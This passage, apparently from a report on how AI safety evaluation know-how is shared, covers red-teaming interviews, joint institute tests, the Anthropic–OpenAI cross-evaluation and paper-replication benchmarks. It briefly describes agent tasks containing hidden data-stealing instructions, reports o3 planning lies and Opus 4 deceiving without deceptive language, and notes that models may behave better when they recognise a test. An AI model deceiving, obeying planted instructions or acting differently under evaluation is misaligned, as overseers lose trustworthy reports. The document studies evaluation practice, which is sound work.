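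At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams develop the fixes. Eleven people in Ren and colleagues' study said red teaming began only after the software was built, and four said it sometimes came just before release. A serious finding at that stage can delay the release. One contractor said that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that they should let the blue team, which was defending the system, win. Another found a flaw in a weather-prediction system that the defenders had no way to repair, and the managers ordered the testers to stop. An engineer at an online shop said her company aimed to be the second-least compliant in the industry, because regulators would probably not single it out.

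Collins would class this as concealed knowledge, since no company is likely to publish it. But learning of it would not give another team the power to get its own findings fixed, just as the junior doctor who knew how to insert a line safely could not overrule his consultant. Ren and colleagues interviewed nobody at Western companies, so they cannot tell from their study whether the problem is worse in China. Earlier research they cite on AI ethics staff also found that launch dates took priority.

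### Shared lists, datasets and tools

People have already turned much of red teaming into files, which is the best evidence that it doesn't have to pass from person to person. Microsoft has released PyRIT, a free program that includes test prompts, automated methods for probing a model, and tools for scoring the answers. The company moved from fully manual testing to testing with automated support, which let it cover more risks and estimate how often each failure occurs. A developer that has never spoken to Microsoft can download the same program, ready to use.

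Datasets can reach a scale that no group of experts could match. One participant in the 2026 study had run competitions that produced more than two million chats, far too many for people to read. Datasets also let newcomers compare their results with earlier work, and some participants chose a dataset for that reason.

Packaged prompt collections also pass on mistakes. Participants complained that well-known collections contained many rewordings of the same request, so a model could do well on a long list that tested only a few things. One participant thought 100 copyright prompts in a standard collection were mislabelled, so he removed them, but someone with less experience might have kept them.

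Written knowledge of how to attack a model also goes out of date, because developers read published attacks and train their models to resist them. A laser, by contrast, still works after its design is published. A manager in China told testers to use their imagination, saying that engineers would already have fixed anything documented online. Ren and colleagues think this advice is a mistake because it discourages testers from checking known weaknesses thoroughly. But the manager was probably right that a list of old attacks is poor preparation for finding new ones.

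People working on standards would like to write down more of the practice, but this is hard while people still disagree about what red teaming is. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported on a December 2024 workshop where people from government, universities and companies agreed that red teaming had no established best practices. People also used the term interchangeably with elicitation. One interviewee told Singh and colleagues that the definition of red teaming was still "being discovered".

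CSET suggested that testers always include a version of the model without its safeguards, to see what the safeguards add. It also proposed that a body such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology collect and publish good practice. Workshop participants wanted companies to be more open, while CSET accepted that companies have commercial and security reasons to withhold details. CSET also observed that smaller organisations were already trying to imitate the leading companies as best they could. Much of what those organisations lack may therefore be concealed knowledge that the leading companies could write down.

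Lack of access can be an obstacle too. One laboratory in the 2026 study lost its access to OpenAI's models because its tests had to produce harmful text, which broke the terms of use, so its researchers needed the company's permission more than its advice.

### What automation still misses

Eleven of the 15 red teamers interviewed in China had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on them, complaining that the tools were inaccurate or did not fit the job. OpenAI has since built GPT-Red, an automated attacker that did better than human red teamers in a test of one kind of attack, so these complaints may already be out of date.

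Bullwinkel and colleagues named three kinds of judgment for which Microsoft still needed people. Specialists had to assess answers about medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, because models were less reliable at grading other models' answers in those fields. People from different cultures had to say what counts as harm in each. Testers had to use their own emotional reactions to imagine how an upset user would take a reply. This experience was with 2024 models. Models now know far more about specialist subjects, so the need for specialists has probably shrunk the most.

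More capable models do not remove the other two so easily, because these depend partly on whose standards should apply. A model could learn to predict how a panel of Korean teenagers would rate a reply, but somebody would still have to decide that their opinion matters. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that their participants often skipped this decision and tested for harm to users in general. Nineteen of the 22 also tested only single questions and answers, so they would miss harm that builds up over a conversation. Participants could automate tests of whole conversations too, and a few already studied conversations, but a tool built around single questions will not prompt its users to do so.

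Most participants trusted people's judgment over a model's, partly because a model may score the same answer differently at different times. But human markers can be careless, and one participant worried that anonymous online workers rush the task to get paid.

A researcher in China thought that experts would have to supply the first examples whenever a tool moved into a new field. If so, someone must have the skill before anyone can build it into a tool. But one company could do that for many others, which is much cheaper than sending staff to each of them.

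### Limits of the interviews

People who are proud of a skill may exaggerate how mysterious it is, and may gain from doing so. One of Inie and colleagues' participants said he wanted someone to hire him for this work. The researchers also chose people who were unusually keen and successful, so they heard little from those who tried red teaming and gave up. They cite an experiment by Yu and colleagues with 92 people from varied backgrounds. Participants without special training could get past a chatbot's safeguards, although those who rated their knowledge of the subject more highly tended to do better. So experience seems to help, but beginners can do at least the simpler part of the job.

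Interviews are also an awkward way to study tacit knowledge, because people cannot report what they do without realizing it. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that watching people work might uncover more of it. They chose interviews partly because companies keep red teaming confidential, and partly because an observer sees what people do but not why. To discourage participants from giving overly neat accounts of their work, they read each person's publications beforehand and asked about particular decisions. The demonstrations in the 2023 study went a little further, but they offered only an hour on a shared screen, while Collins spent days in the Glasgow laboratory.

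The samples are also limited. The 2026 study includes few people from companies, and the Chinese study consists largely of newcomers. Newcomers may call something intuition because nobody has explained it to them, even if a more experienced colleague easily could.

None of these studies compared people who learned red teaming beside an expert with people who learned it by reading. A developer could make that comparison with its own recruits by giving one group papers, datasets and a tool such as PyRIT, letting a second group also message experienced testers with questions, and having a third sit with those testers for a month. Each group would then test copies of a model in which the developer had planted flaws. If the second group did as well as the third, the case for visits would look much weaker. The trial would need a fair number of recruits because testers differ so much in talent,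 and it would measure only how well they find the kinds of flaw the developer thought to plant.

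## Joint tests in which institutions run the same evaluation

Government AI safety institutes, which test advanced models, have run the same evaluations in different countries to check whether two capable teams with the same written instructions would get the same result. Interviews can't show this. Ten members, including the US, the UK, the European Union, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, set up a network in November 2024, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES. China is not a member.

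### A school mathematics test

Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the first exercise. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download. They wanted to compare their methods, so they used public tests that were probably too easy to reveal anything new about the model.

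One of these was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. All three teams showed the model eight solved problems before each question and had it reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. Technical staff from the three institutes met every week, and each team wrote down its settings. Yet the model scored 89.9% in Singapore's run, 94.8% in the UK's and 96.4% in the US's. It made almost three times as many mistakes in Singapore's run as in the American one.

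Many things could have caused this. Teams can end up with slightly different versions of a test or a model, run the model on different hardware, or use a compressed copy whose numbers are less precise. To find the cause, the three teams exchanged their code and output logs, read transcripts together and debugged the code. They traced the gap to two details:

- **The token limit**, which caps the length of a reply. (A token is a word or part of a word.) A model that reasons step by step gives its answer last, so a low limit can cut the reply off before the answer.
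- **Output parsing**, in which a program picks the final answer out of the reply. If the program expects "18" and the model writes "18 dollars", for example, the program may mark a correct answer as wrong.

Singapore's updated score was 96.2%. About 63 more problems in every 1,000 counted as correct, although the model had not improved at mathematics. The UK and US scores still differed by 1.6 points, perhaps because the UK seems to have used different solved problems.

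Mismatched salience fits best among Collins's kinds of tacit knowledge. Nobody was hiding anything, and a token limit can be written in one line. The teams had even listed limits on output length among the settings they recorded, but a list doesn't show which entries will matter. The Glasgow physicists had the same trouble with the grease on the sapphire, even though it had already been mentioned in print.

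The comparison with Collins is loose, though, because he studied learners copying experts, and here three equally qualified teams did the same routine task. Singapore's team probably did not lack skill. The episode is better evidence of how easily a fault in a program can go unnoticed in a published score. Comparing scores with two other teams also helped expose the fault. A team working alone from a paper might have reported 89.9% without suspecting anything.

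### Whether the logs or the meetings closed the gap

The teams met weekly and also shared files, so the pilot can't cleanly separate the effects of the two. The order of events suggests that the files mattered more, because the gap appeared when the teams were already meeting and documenting their choices, and they found its cause once they had each other's code and logs. An outsider with the same files could have listed the problems that one team's program marked right and the other's marked wrong, and read those replies, in perhaps a day.

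But people hand over untidy code and raw logs more readily to colleagues they will speak to next week than to the public, and the meetings gave the teams a reason to look for the cause. The meetings may therefore have mattered mostly because they led the teams to share files. The institutes could have tested this by giving a fourth team the code and logs but no meetings, and a fifth team the meetings but no files.

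A developer that wants others to be able to reproduce its evaluation would probably help them more by releasing the model's reply to every question, with the mark it received, than by describing the method at greater length. This applies to tests with one right answer, such as arithmetic, where anyone can see when the program has marked a correct reply as wrong.

### Prompt effort and elicitation

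The same three institutes also ran SQuAD 2.0, which asks a model questions about a passage, including some that the passage does not answer. For this test, they deliberately wrote different prompts to see how much difference it would make.

| Institute | School mathematics | Reading comprehension | Prompt for reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, then 96.2% after debugging | 77.5% | Four solved examples, basic instructions |
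| UK | 94.8% | 73.3% | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4% | 82.7% | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

The American team also spent extra time improving its prompt. Since the teams varied several things at once, nobody can say how much each contributed.

Some of the gain may have come from the form of the answers. The score, F1, is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of the model's words that belong to the correct answer and recall is the share of the correct answer's words that the model gives. If the correct answer is "Denver Broncos" and the model replies "Denver Broncos won easily", precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is about 0.67. A prompt that demands the shortest possible answer would raise F1 to 1, even if the model understood the passage no better.

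All three reading scores are valid, whereas Singapore's first mathematics score was a mistake. The lowest reading score shows how the model performs when simply asked, and the highest is closer to what it can do. The institutes therefore reported the spread of scores across prompts.

Differences in elicitation like these could affect safety decisions. A developer might promise stricter safeguards for any model that scores 80% or more on a test of dangerous knowledge. If prompts mattered as much on that test as on SQuAD, the same model would need the safeguards after the American test but not after the British or Singaporean one.

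In July 2026 the network put its advice on elicitation in writing. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to try different wordings, formats and levels of reasoning effort, and to keep the questions they experiment on separate from those they report. It suggests exploring two to five questions by hand, tuning the prompt on 70–80% of the questions, and keeping the remaining 20–30% unseen until the final score. Otherwise, evaluators can end up with a prompt that suits the quirks of particular questions, which NAAIMES counts among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

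A newcomer can follow that advice from the page, but the percentages do not make it obvious how uncertain the final score can be. If a test has 200 questions, only about 50 are left for the final score, and a score of 50% on 50 questions is uncertain by about 14 points in either direction. NAAIMES does add that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the number of questions usually matters more.

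The document gives less guidance on which prompt to try next, or when to stop. An evaluator who gets 73% must decide whether the model has reached its limit or the prompt is poor, and experienced evaluators presumably rely partly on having seen many models fail. This judgment is one of the least documented parts of evaluation. NAAIMES does tell evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded, and why. If evaluators published those records, readers would learn roughly what Collins wanted scientists to report about the effort behind a result.

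Some of this will stay private. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that network members met in December 2025 and left open what evaluators should share. Canada's institute has since argued for as much openness as possible, except about matters such as attack methods and test questions on weapons or hacking. A developer new to safety work would most need to learn elicitation for those tests.

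### Nine languages and two judges

Two more joint exercises followed in 2025. The first, in February, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The second, published in July, covered agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task. Nine members took part, but the US did not.

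Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give the full account in *International Joint Testing Exercise*. Half of the exercise concerned fraud and leaks of private information. The institutes prepared 156 tasks in English and translated them into eight other languages, including French and Telugu. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful. In others the request was innocent, but a file or web page contained hidden instructions to steal data, or the safe course was to ask a question first.

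Singapore ran the main tests for everyone on its own software, which avoided the problem of three teams getting three different scores. The difficult part was deciding what counted as safe. Two other models judged the records, and people fluent in each language marked the same records by hand. On average, one judge model disagreed with the human markers in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%. For some languages, the disagreement rate exceeded 35%.

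Judges were usually more lenient than people, though stricter in Mandarin. In some tasks an agent began carrying out a harmful request, then paused to ask the user for details. People marked this as unsafe, but a judge sometimes passed it because the agent had not finished. In one case a judge noted that the agent had begun the task but still labelled the outcome an outright refusal.

These percentages overstate the judges' mistakes because the human markers were also inconsistent. They differed over whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name, and whether unblocking a website is always unsafe. Some markers avoided a verdict on cases like these, while others forced themselves to choose. The judges were 2025 models, and newer ones probably make fewer plain errors such as the mislabelled refusal, but better models would not settle disagreements over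 questions such as whether the doctor should get the data.

This is close to Collins's ostensive knowledge. The institutes refined their definitions of safe behaviour in discussion during the marking. Files alone would have helped less here than in the mathematics test, because a log can show that two markers disagreed about the doctor, but someone still has to choose which of them to follow.

Once people have made that choice, they can write it down. Seah and colleagues recommend agreeing on what counts as a pass and a fail for each ambiguous task before the test starts. They also had to rewrite the instructions to the judge models, because the first version described only ways to fail and the judges sometimes flagged a failure even when the agent had done well. The second version also described ways to succeed. Singapore kept the judges' verdicts off the main marking sheets, because people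 in the previous exercise had said the verdicts might influence them. Another team can now adopt these practices without having sat through the discussions.

The results about the models are weaker than those about method. The institutes ran each task once per model and language, and a difference of two percentage points between languages amounts to about three tasks.

### Reading transcripts

The other half of the July exercise tested hacking skills. Institutes from the UK, the EU and Australia ran two open models on two public sets of tasks, Cybench (40 tasks) and Intercode (79), in which an agent has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. This time they began with identical settings to check that their set-ups agreed, before each institute varied something different.

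No American institute took part in the exercise, but the participating institutes used a version of Cybench that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had built. They already knew the American institute well, though, and institutes without that familiarity might have found the code harder to use.

Five institutes then divided up the analysis of the transcripts. They worked from a list of questions, such as whether the agent repeated itself, gave up, misused its tools or ran out of tokens. A list like this lets institutes share the reading, but using it takes some skill. For example, one question is whether the agent favours implausible approaches, and a reader has to know something about hacking to recognise them.

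Scores alone did not show why the models failed Cybench tasks. Model E had used up its tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts, but when the institutes doubled the limit from 2.5 to 5 million tokens, it solved hardly any more tasks. It had been spending its tokens on unproductive searches. Model F seldom reached the limit because it tended to give up early. A low token limit had been part of the problem in Singapore's test but not here, and the institutes could tell the difference only by changing the limit and looking at what the models had done.

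In 13–40% of the tasks they failed, the agents ran into bugs in the simulated computer, such as missing files. These bugs may have made the scores understate what the models could do, though the agents could still have solved the tasks another way, and stronger models probably would have. The language tests had a similar bug when a translator changed a name in a task but not in the tool that the task relied on.

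Even a careful report can mislead a reader about a detail. UK AISI's public summary, *International joint testing exercise*, states that Model F's accuracy fell as the temperature rose and that Model E's barely changed. The full report states the opposite. A reader would notice the discrepancy only by comparing the two, and could then settle it with an email. The full report suggests that temperature affected the models differently because other settings already limited how random Model F's choices could be, so running both models at the same temperature did not put them under the same conditions.

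The number of attempts also matters. On 57% of the Intercode tasks, Model F succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others. A model that solves a task 30% of the time has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in ten tries. An evaluator who counts any success would therefore probably record the task as solved, while one who averages the attempts would record about 0.3, and both might call the result the model's "success rate".

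NAAIMES recommends reading the transcripts of failed or odd runs first, sorting the failures into types, and then using keyword searches or another model to check the rest. People should review a sample of what the other model finds. This helps most with failures that somebody has already noticed, since a search finds what its author thought to look for. Evaluators also want to know whether a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better as a result. NAAIMES points out that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, in which case the transcript won't show that it did.

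A case from 2026 shows how evaluators can miss an unfamiliar detail. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes tests of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model protected by filters. In Anthropic's own apps, when a filter flagged a prompt, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. One of these apps, Claude Code, noted the switch in a separate log entry, so evaluators who read only the answers would have credited the newer model with the older one's work. Through the interface that most evaluators used, a flagged prompt produced a refusal. Some evaluators counted the refusal as a failure, while others retried the prompt with the older model. Now that the problem has been published, other evaluators can check for it.

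### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models

In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on the other company's public models. Both switched off some of the filters around their models for the tests. They published their findings at the same time in August. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), none of the models seemed seriously misaligned, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more likely than OpenAI's o3 to help with misuse.

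heise's *Jailbreak or drug lab?* points out that each company used its own procedures, so the two reports can't be compared directly. The exercise was therefore not a joint test in the institutes' sense, but it does show how a test works when its designers run it on a model they don't know well.

OpenAI (2025) said it was not trying to make exact comparisons, partly because "deep familiarity with our own models" made it hard to do so fairly. It used its internal tests with few adjustments, and had built several of them around its own models' weaknesses. In one test, OpenAI replayed to Claude conversations in which human red teamers had led particular OpenAI models to break their instructions. The Claude models did even better than o3, which OpenAI said was to be expected because the attacks were aimed at its own models. For the same reason, a new model's good results on attacks downloaded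 from another company may overstate its robustness.

Differences between the companies' products also affected the tests. OpenAI's models accept instructions in a "developer message" as well as in the usual system message. Claude has no equivalent, so OpenAI left developer messages out to keep the comparison fair, which put its own models at a disadvantage. In a test where the model plays a mathematics tutor who must not give away the answer, GPT-4.1 did poorly without the developer message and scored above 0.75 with it.

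OpenAI's most instructive problem was with an automated grader. In a test called StrongREJECT, OpenAI gave each model 60 forbidden requests, disguised in about 20 ways, and the grader scored how harmful the replies were. The Claude models did slightly worse than o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff then read many of the apparent failures and concluded that most of the difference came from grader errors, which tended to occur when a model steered the user towards something harmless instead of refusing bluntly.

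For example, one landlord who despised babies, old people and disabled people asked for a professional, legal way to turn them away. The grader passed Claude Sonnet 4, which refused, and failed Claude Opus 4, which listed lawful criteria for choosing tenants, such as credit scores and rental history. It made such errors with every model, but more often with Claude. OpenAI may have developed the grader mainly on its own models' refusals, without realising how much it depended on their style. If so, this would be a good example of unrecognised knowledge, which OpenAI discovered by reading transcripts, without a visit from Anthropic.

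Transcripts can also be harder to read when they come from an unfamiliar model. OpenAI found that o3 was usually explicit in its reasoning when it planned to lie, whereas Opus 4 seemed to avoid the language of deception even when it deceived. Opus 4 may be less open, or OpenAI's staff, who had read far more of o3's reasoning than of Claude's, may have missed signs that Anthropic's staff would have recognised. The exercise can't show which explanation is right, because the two companies' teams didn't interpret the same transcripts.

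Anthropic had also built its tools around its own models. VentureBeat quotes the company as saying it left out o3-pro because the model was "not compatible with the API that our tooling best supports". An unofficial summary of Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, lists further limits. Most of the tests used a text-based set-up that went against OpenAI's advice on how to use its models, which may have put its reasoning models at a disadvantage. Some relied on writing the beginning of the model's reply, which OpenAI does not let outsiders do. Anthropic also relied heavily on Claude models to summarise and score the results.

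Although the two companies are rivals, OpenAI said the tests were "overall straightforward to run". It was harder to know which results to believe, and for that each company needed people who knew the model. Closer contact would probably help, such as staff from both companies reading transcripts together or an embedded assessor spending months with one developer's models. Anthropic said that no single team can explore every useful way to design test scenarios, and that the tests work better when organisations compare notes. It also said that testing OpenAI's models had improved its own tools.

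### Inspect, Moonshot and written guidance

Institutes have built part of the skill of evaluation into software. The UK institute's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot come with many public tests, send questions to a model, handle errors and record the results. NAAIMES recommends such platforms because evaluators who write everything themselves introduce their own bugs. A small team can start from a working test, much as a laboratory could buy a TEA laser instead of building one.

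Users of these platforms choose some settings themselves, such as the token limit, and can choose them badly. The institutes used both Inspect and Moonshot in the 2024 pilot, and their mathematics scores still differed. If all three had used one identical test file, the gap would have disappeared, but they might have agreed on a wrong number. With Singapore's original settings in that file, for example, all three might have reported about 90% and taken their agreement as confirmation. Some variety in the code helps to catch errors, but tracing the differences takes time.

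Written guidance has so far covered the easier part of the work. The 2026 document covers automated tests, mostly of capabilities, that others have already designed. It leaves out red teaming, agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, how to design a new evaluation, and how to interpret the results. The joint exercises and interviews found that these areas need the most judgment. NAAIMES refers readers to other sources on some of them, including a joint paper by the British and American institutes on how to read logs.

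The institutes seem to have moved from joint tests towards guidance. Their account of a 2026 meeting in Seoul, UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), mentions no fourth joint test and says advice on agents will come next. The guidance came out of repeated contact. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, describes a meeting in San Diego in December 2025 where members and companies reached a first consensus. People who had compared results face to face wrote down what they agreed on, and evaluators who have never met them can now use it. A Chinese developer can read the document as easily as a British one, but had no part in deciding its contents.

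Companies release such tools too. In 2025 Anthropic published Petri, a free program in which AI agents set up situations to test another model, and listed it on its *Alignment Science Blog*. UK AISI then built its own tool on top of Petri. AISI staff worried that models notice when they are being tested, so they made the test resemble a coding assistant's work inside an AI company. They could do this because they understood the problem well enough to see what Petri lacked.

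## Attempts to rebuild published methods from the paper

A developer outside the institutes' network has to start from what other people publish. Machine-learning researchers regularly do the same, writing their own version of a published method and checking whether it works as well as the original. Since 2025, researchers have also set AI agents to do this, on more papers than a few people could get through. Rebuilding a method doesn't require visiting the original authors, so the results show how far a reader can get with a paper and anything released with it.

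### How two teams rebuilt RLHF

The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. Companies use it to make models less harmful as well as more helpful, so it is a safety practice. In 2020, OpenAI described how it used RLHF to train models to summarise Reddit posts, and in 2022 it described how it used RLHF to train general assistants.

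RLHF usually has three steps:

1. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developer trains a model to imitate them.
2. The developer shows people pairs of answers that models have written, and they pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices. If two answers score r₁ and r₂, it predicts that people will prefer the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)), so a lead of one point means about 73%.
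3. The model from step 1 writes new answers, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts it in small steps to raise its scores. Its reward is the score minus a penalty that grows as its answers drift away from those of the step 1 model. The penalty keeps it close to the kind of answer that the reward model learned to score.

The method is short to outline but was hard to make work. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), Zheng, Dou and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, wrote that training often failed repeatedly and that the "huge trial and error cost" put researchers off attempting it. Step 3 involves four models at once: the one in training, the copy from step 1, the reward model, and another that predicts future rewards. PPO was also sensitive to its settings. Earlier studies had found that many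 small design decisions, which papers usually left out, made a large difference to the result.

"Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I: PPO" compares many ways of implementing each part of PPO and combines the best into a version called PPO-max. It finds that limiting how far training can move the model matters most. With models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, it reports results comparable to ChatGPT's.

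Zheng and colleagues learned some things that an engineer might otherwise pick up from a coworker. The obvious numbers to watch during training are the reward and the loss, which is the quantity the algorithm tries to reduce. They found that the length of the answers, the unpredictability of the text, and the model's drift from its starting point were better signs of trouble. They published these findings along with their code and their reward models in Chinese and English.

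A second team, with members from Hugging Face, the Montreal institute Mila and the Chinese company NetEase, revisited OpenAI's 2020 summarisation work in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch et al., 2024). They chose summarisation because summaries are short and easy to judge, which let them experiment quickly. They reproduced OpenAI's finding that larger models do better at every step. Their models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters also outperformed the 1.3-billion-parameter model OpenAI had released, as one would expect of larger models.

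They listed more than 20 details that matter. One concerns the special marker at the end of each training example, which teaches the model to stop writing. The examples differ in length, so programmers fill out the short ones with padding, which the training program ignores. Many programmers use the end marker as the padding too. The program then ignores the real end marker as well, and the trained model often carries on after its summary should have finished. This is a clear case of mismatched salience, because few authors would think to describe their padding and few readers would think to ask about it.

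Another detail is how to initialize the reward model's last layer, which produces the score. Its weights start out small and random, and OpenAI's paper gave their distribution as N(0, 1/(d + 1)), where d is the width of the model. Huang and colleagues call this a minor typo, because OpenAI's code uses N(0, 1/√(d + 1)). With d = 4,095, the second number is 1/4,096 in the paper and 1/64 in the code, so someone who used the printed formula could start with weights 64 times too small.

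The printed formula may be correct. Mathematicians usually put the variance in that position, while programmers often put the standard deviation, which is its square root. Huang and colleagues seem to mean the standard deviation, but if OpenAI meant the variance, its paper and code agree. A reader needs the code to know which was meant.

### What the two teams had besides text

Both teams had more than the published text to work from. Zheng and colleagues could compare their models with ChatGPT, a working example of what they were trying to build. Huang and colleagues had OpenAI's code, its released model, and its data, including about 93,000 training comparisons between summaries. They also had computers with eight H100 chips, among the most powerful then on sale, and Shengyi Huang had already written about the hidden details of PPO.

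The comparisons probably helped in a way that a longer paper could not have. The people who made them only had to say which summary was better, without defining a good summary, and the reward model learned their taste from the examples. RLHF is therefore a way of passing on judgment that nobody has put into words, and OpenAI could share it with strangers in a file. But the judgment covered a narrow range. Huang and colleagues' reward models were less accurate on pairs of summaries from sources unlike those in the training data.

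The two rebuilds also made later ones easier, because anyone can now download the code and read the lists of pitfalls. Other researchers have simplified the method. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model or PPO, and is already implemented in popular software libraries. So a later developer needs less of the know-how that the Fudan team worked out, much as a buyer of a TEA laser did not need to know how to build one.

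We can't conclude that papers plus effort are always enough. Collins tried to find every British laboratory that had tried to build the laser, including those that failed. Nobody seems to have done the same for RLHF, and a team that gave up after six months would have had little to publish.

For machine learning more generally, *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites Edward Raff's 2019 report that he had reproduced 162 of 255 papers, or 64%, without using the authors' code. That is far better than the laser builders did from print. But Raff may have asked the authors questions, so 64% may overestimate how often the text alone is enough.

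### PaperBench

OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests how well AI agents can rebuild research from 20 papers that stood out at a 2024 machine-learning conference. An agent receives a paper and must write code that repeats its experiments. It may search the web but may not look at the original code. The testers then run the agent's code on a fresh computer, and a language model marks the outcome against a detailed list of requirements, which total 8,316 across the 20 papers. The requirements cover what the code contains, whether it ran, and whether the results match the paper's.

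The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. Starace and colleagues also recruited eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were working towards one. Three of them tried each paper, and only the best attempt counted. On three papers, they scored 41.4% after 48 hours. The comparable model score is 26.6%, from OpenAI's o1 on the same three papers. The model was ahead at first but hardly improved after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about a day.

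Skilled people with two days therefore met 41% of the requirements. Each worked part-time over a few weeks, usually with a single modest graphics chip, and might have met more with more time. The papers left so much open that Starace and colleagues asked the original authors for clarifications and gave these to every person and agent along with the paper, so the 41% does not measure what a paper conveys alone.

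The marking scheme also required contact with each paper's authors, one of whom helped to write its list of requirements. This took several weeks per paper. Starace and colleagues also found it hard to train other people to write lists of the quality they wanted. Designing a good test thus seems to have been hard to teach through instructions, at least in this team.

By 2026 some developers were reporting scores of around 90% on PaperBench. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, gives 93.0% for its own Qwen3.8-Max, 90.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Qwen used the "Code-Dev" version of the test, in which the marker reads the agent's code but nobody runs it. The comparable earlier score is therefore the 43.4% that o1 achieved on the same version in 2025, not 21%.

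Scores on the full test have risen more slowly. In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the test on all 20 papers and executed the code.

| Version of PaperBench | Year | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% |
| Full | 2026 | Codex with GPT-5.5 | 29.5% |
| Full | 2026 | AiScientist with GLM-5 | 33.7% |
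| Code only | 2025 | o1 | 43.4% |
| Code only | 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.3% |
| Code only | 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88.8% |
| Code only | 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5% |
| Code only | 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | 93.0% |

The table mixes different graders, time limits and chips, so small differences in score mean little. It also has no full-test score for the strongest models, which would probably beat GPT-5.5. *GPT-5.2-Codex*, OpenAI's safety report on an earlier model, says only that the model set a new high among OpenAI's own models on a 10-paper subset, and shows the score in a chart.

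Still, the large gap between the two versions is informative. Starace and colleagues point out that nobody can fully check code by reading it, and they found only a weak correlation between o1's scores on the two versions. An agent can write a program that contains everything the paper mentions and still get the wrong answer because of something the paper leaves out, which may be as small as the padding in RLHF. The gap may also have more ordinary causes. For example, some experiments may not finish within a day on one chip, and then the agent gets no credit for results.

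Chen and colleagues' own system, AiScientist, did best on the full test partly because its agents keep shared notes. Each agent records its assumptions, failed runs and diagnoses in files that the next agent reads before starting. Without these files, the score fell by 6.4 points. The files also hold plans, analyses of the paper and summaries of results, so the comparison does not show how much the record of failed runs contributed. Researchers usually leave failed runs out of papers, so a natural next test is whether a second laboratory would benefit from reading about the first one's failures.

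None of the 20 papers is about red teaming or dangerous capabilities. The closest to safety is a study of how DPO changes a model that produces toxic text. AiScientist with GLM-5 scored 41% on it and Codex 46%, each above its own average. That is only one paper, but its scores don't suggest that safety research on open models is unusually hard to rebuild.

### RECLAIM

PaperBench withholds the authors' code from everyone, so it cannot show how much the code would have helped. Salunkhe and colleagues designed RECLAIM to find out. They chose 100 papers from a 2025 conference and gave an agent whatever each paper's authors had released. For each paper, they set one result to reproduce, such as 79.42% accuracy on a standard image classification dataset, along with a tolerance and a limit on computing time. A language model then checked the logs to confirm whether the agent had produced its number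 by running the experiment.

| What the authors released | Papers | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data, no weights | 33 | 27% |
| Data only, no code | 33 | 15% |

The numbers fall in the expected order, but they are weaker evidence than they look because the three groups contain different papers. Researchers who release no code may also write less complete papers, or do work that is harder to repeat for other reasons. A cleaner test would give agents the same papers with and without the code.

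The differences also vary by agent. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best overall, reproduced 41% of the papers in the first group and 12% in the last, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. Its drop from 41% to 27% could easily be due to chance. The other three agents did about as well without the trained weights as with them. All four agents did worst without code.

More surprising is how often agents failed when they had everything. Even the best agent missed 59% of the papers whose authors had released code, data and weights. The reasons are a useful catalogue of what can go wrong between a complete release and a result:

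- **Wrong files.** Agents sometimes ran the wrong one of several released models or datasets. For seven papers, a setting in the released files contradicted the one in the paper.
- **Different computers.** Some of the software the authors relied on had no ready-made version for the testers' machines. One agent failed on several papers for this reason, while DeepSeek's agent rebuilt a missing package from its source code.
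- **Stopping early.** Failed attempts used on average only 29% of their computing budget. These agents lacked the patience that the Glasgow physicists learned from their Russian visitor.
- **No checking along the way.** In 63 of the 400 attempts, the agent wrote the method itself and never compared any part of it with a number in the paper. This was the commonest mistake.
- **Near misses.** In 76 attempts, the agent did the experiment properly and got a number outside the tolerance.

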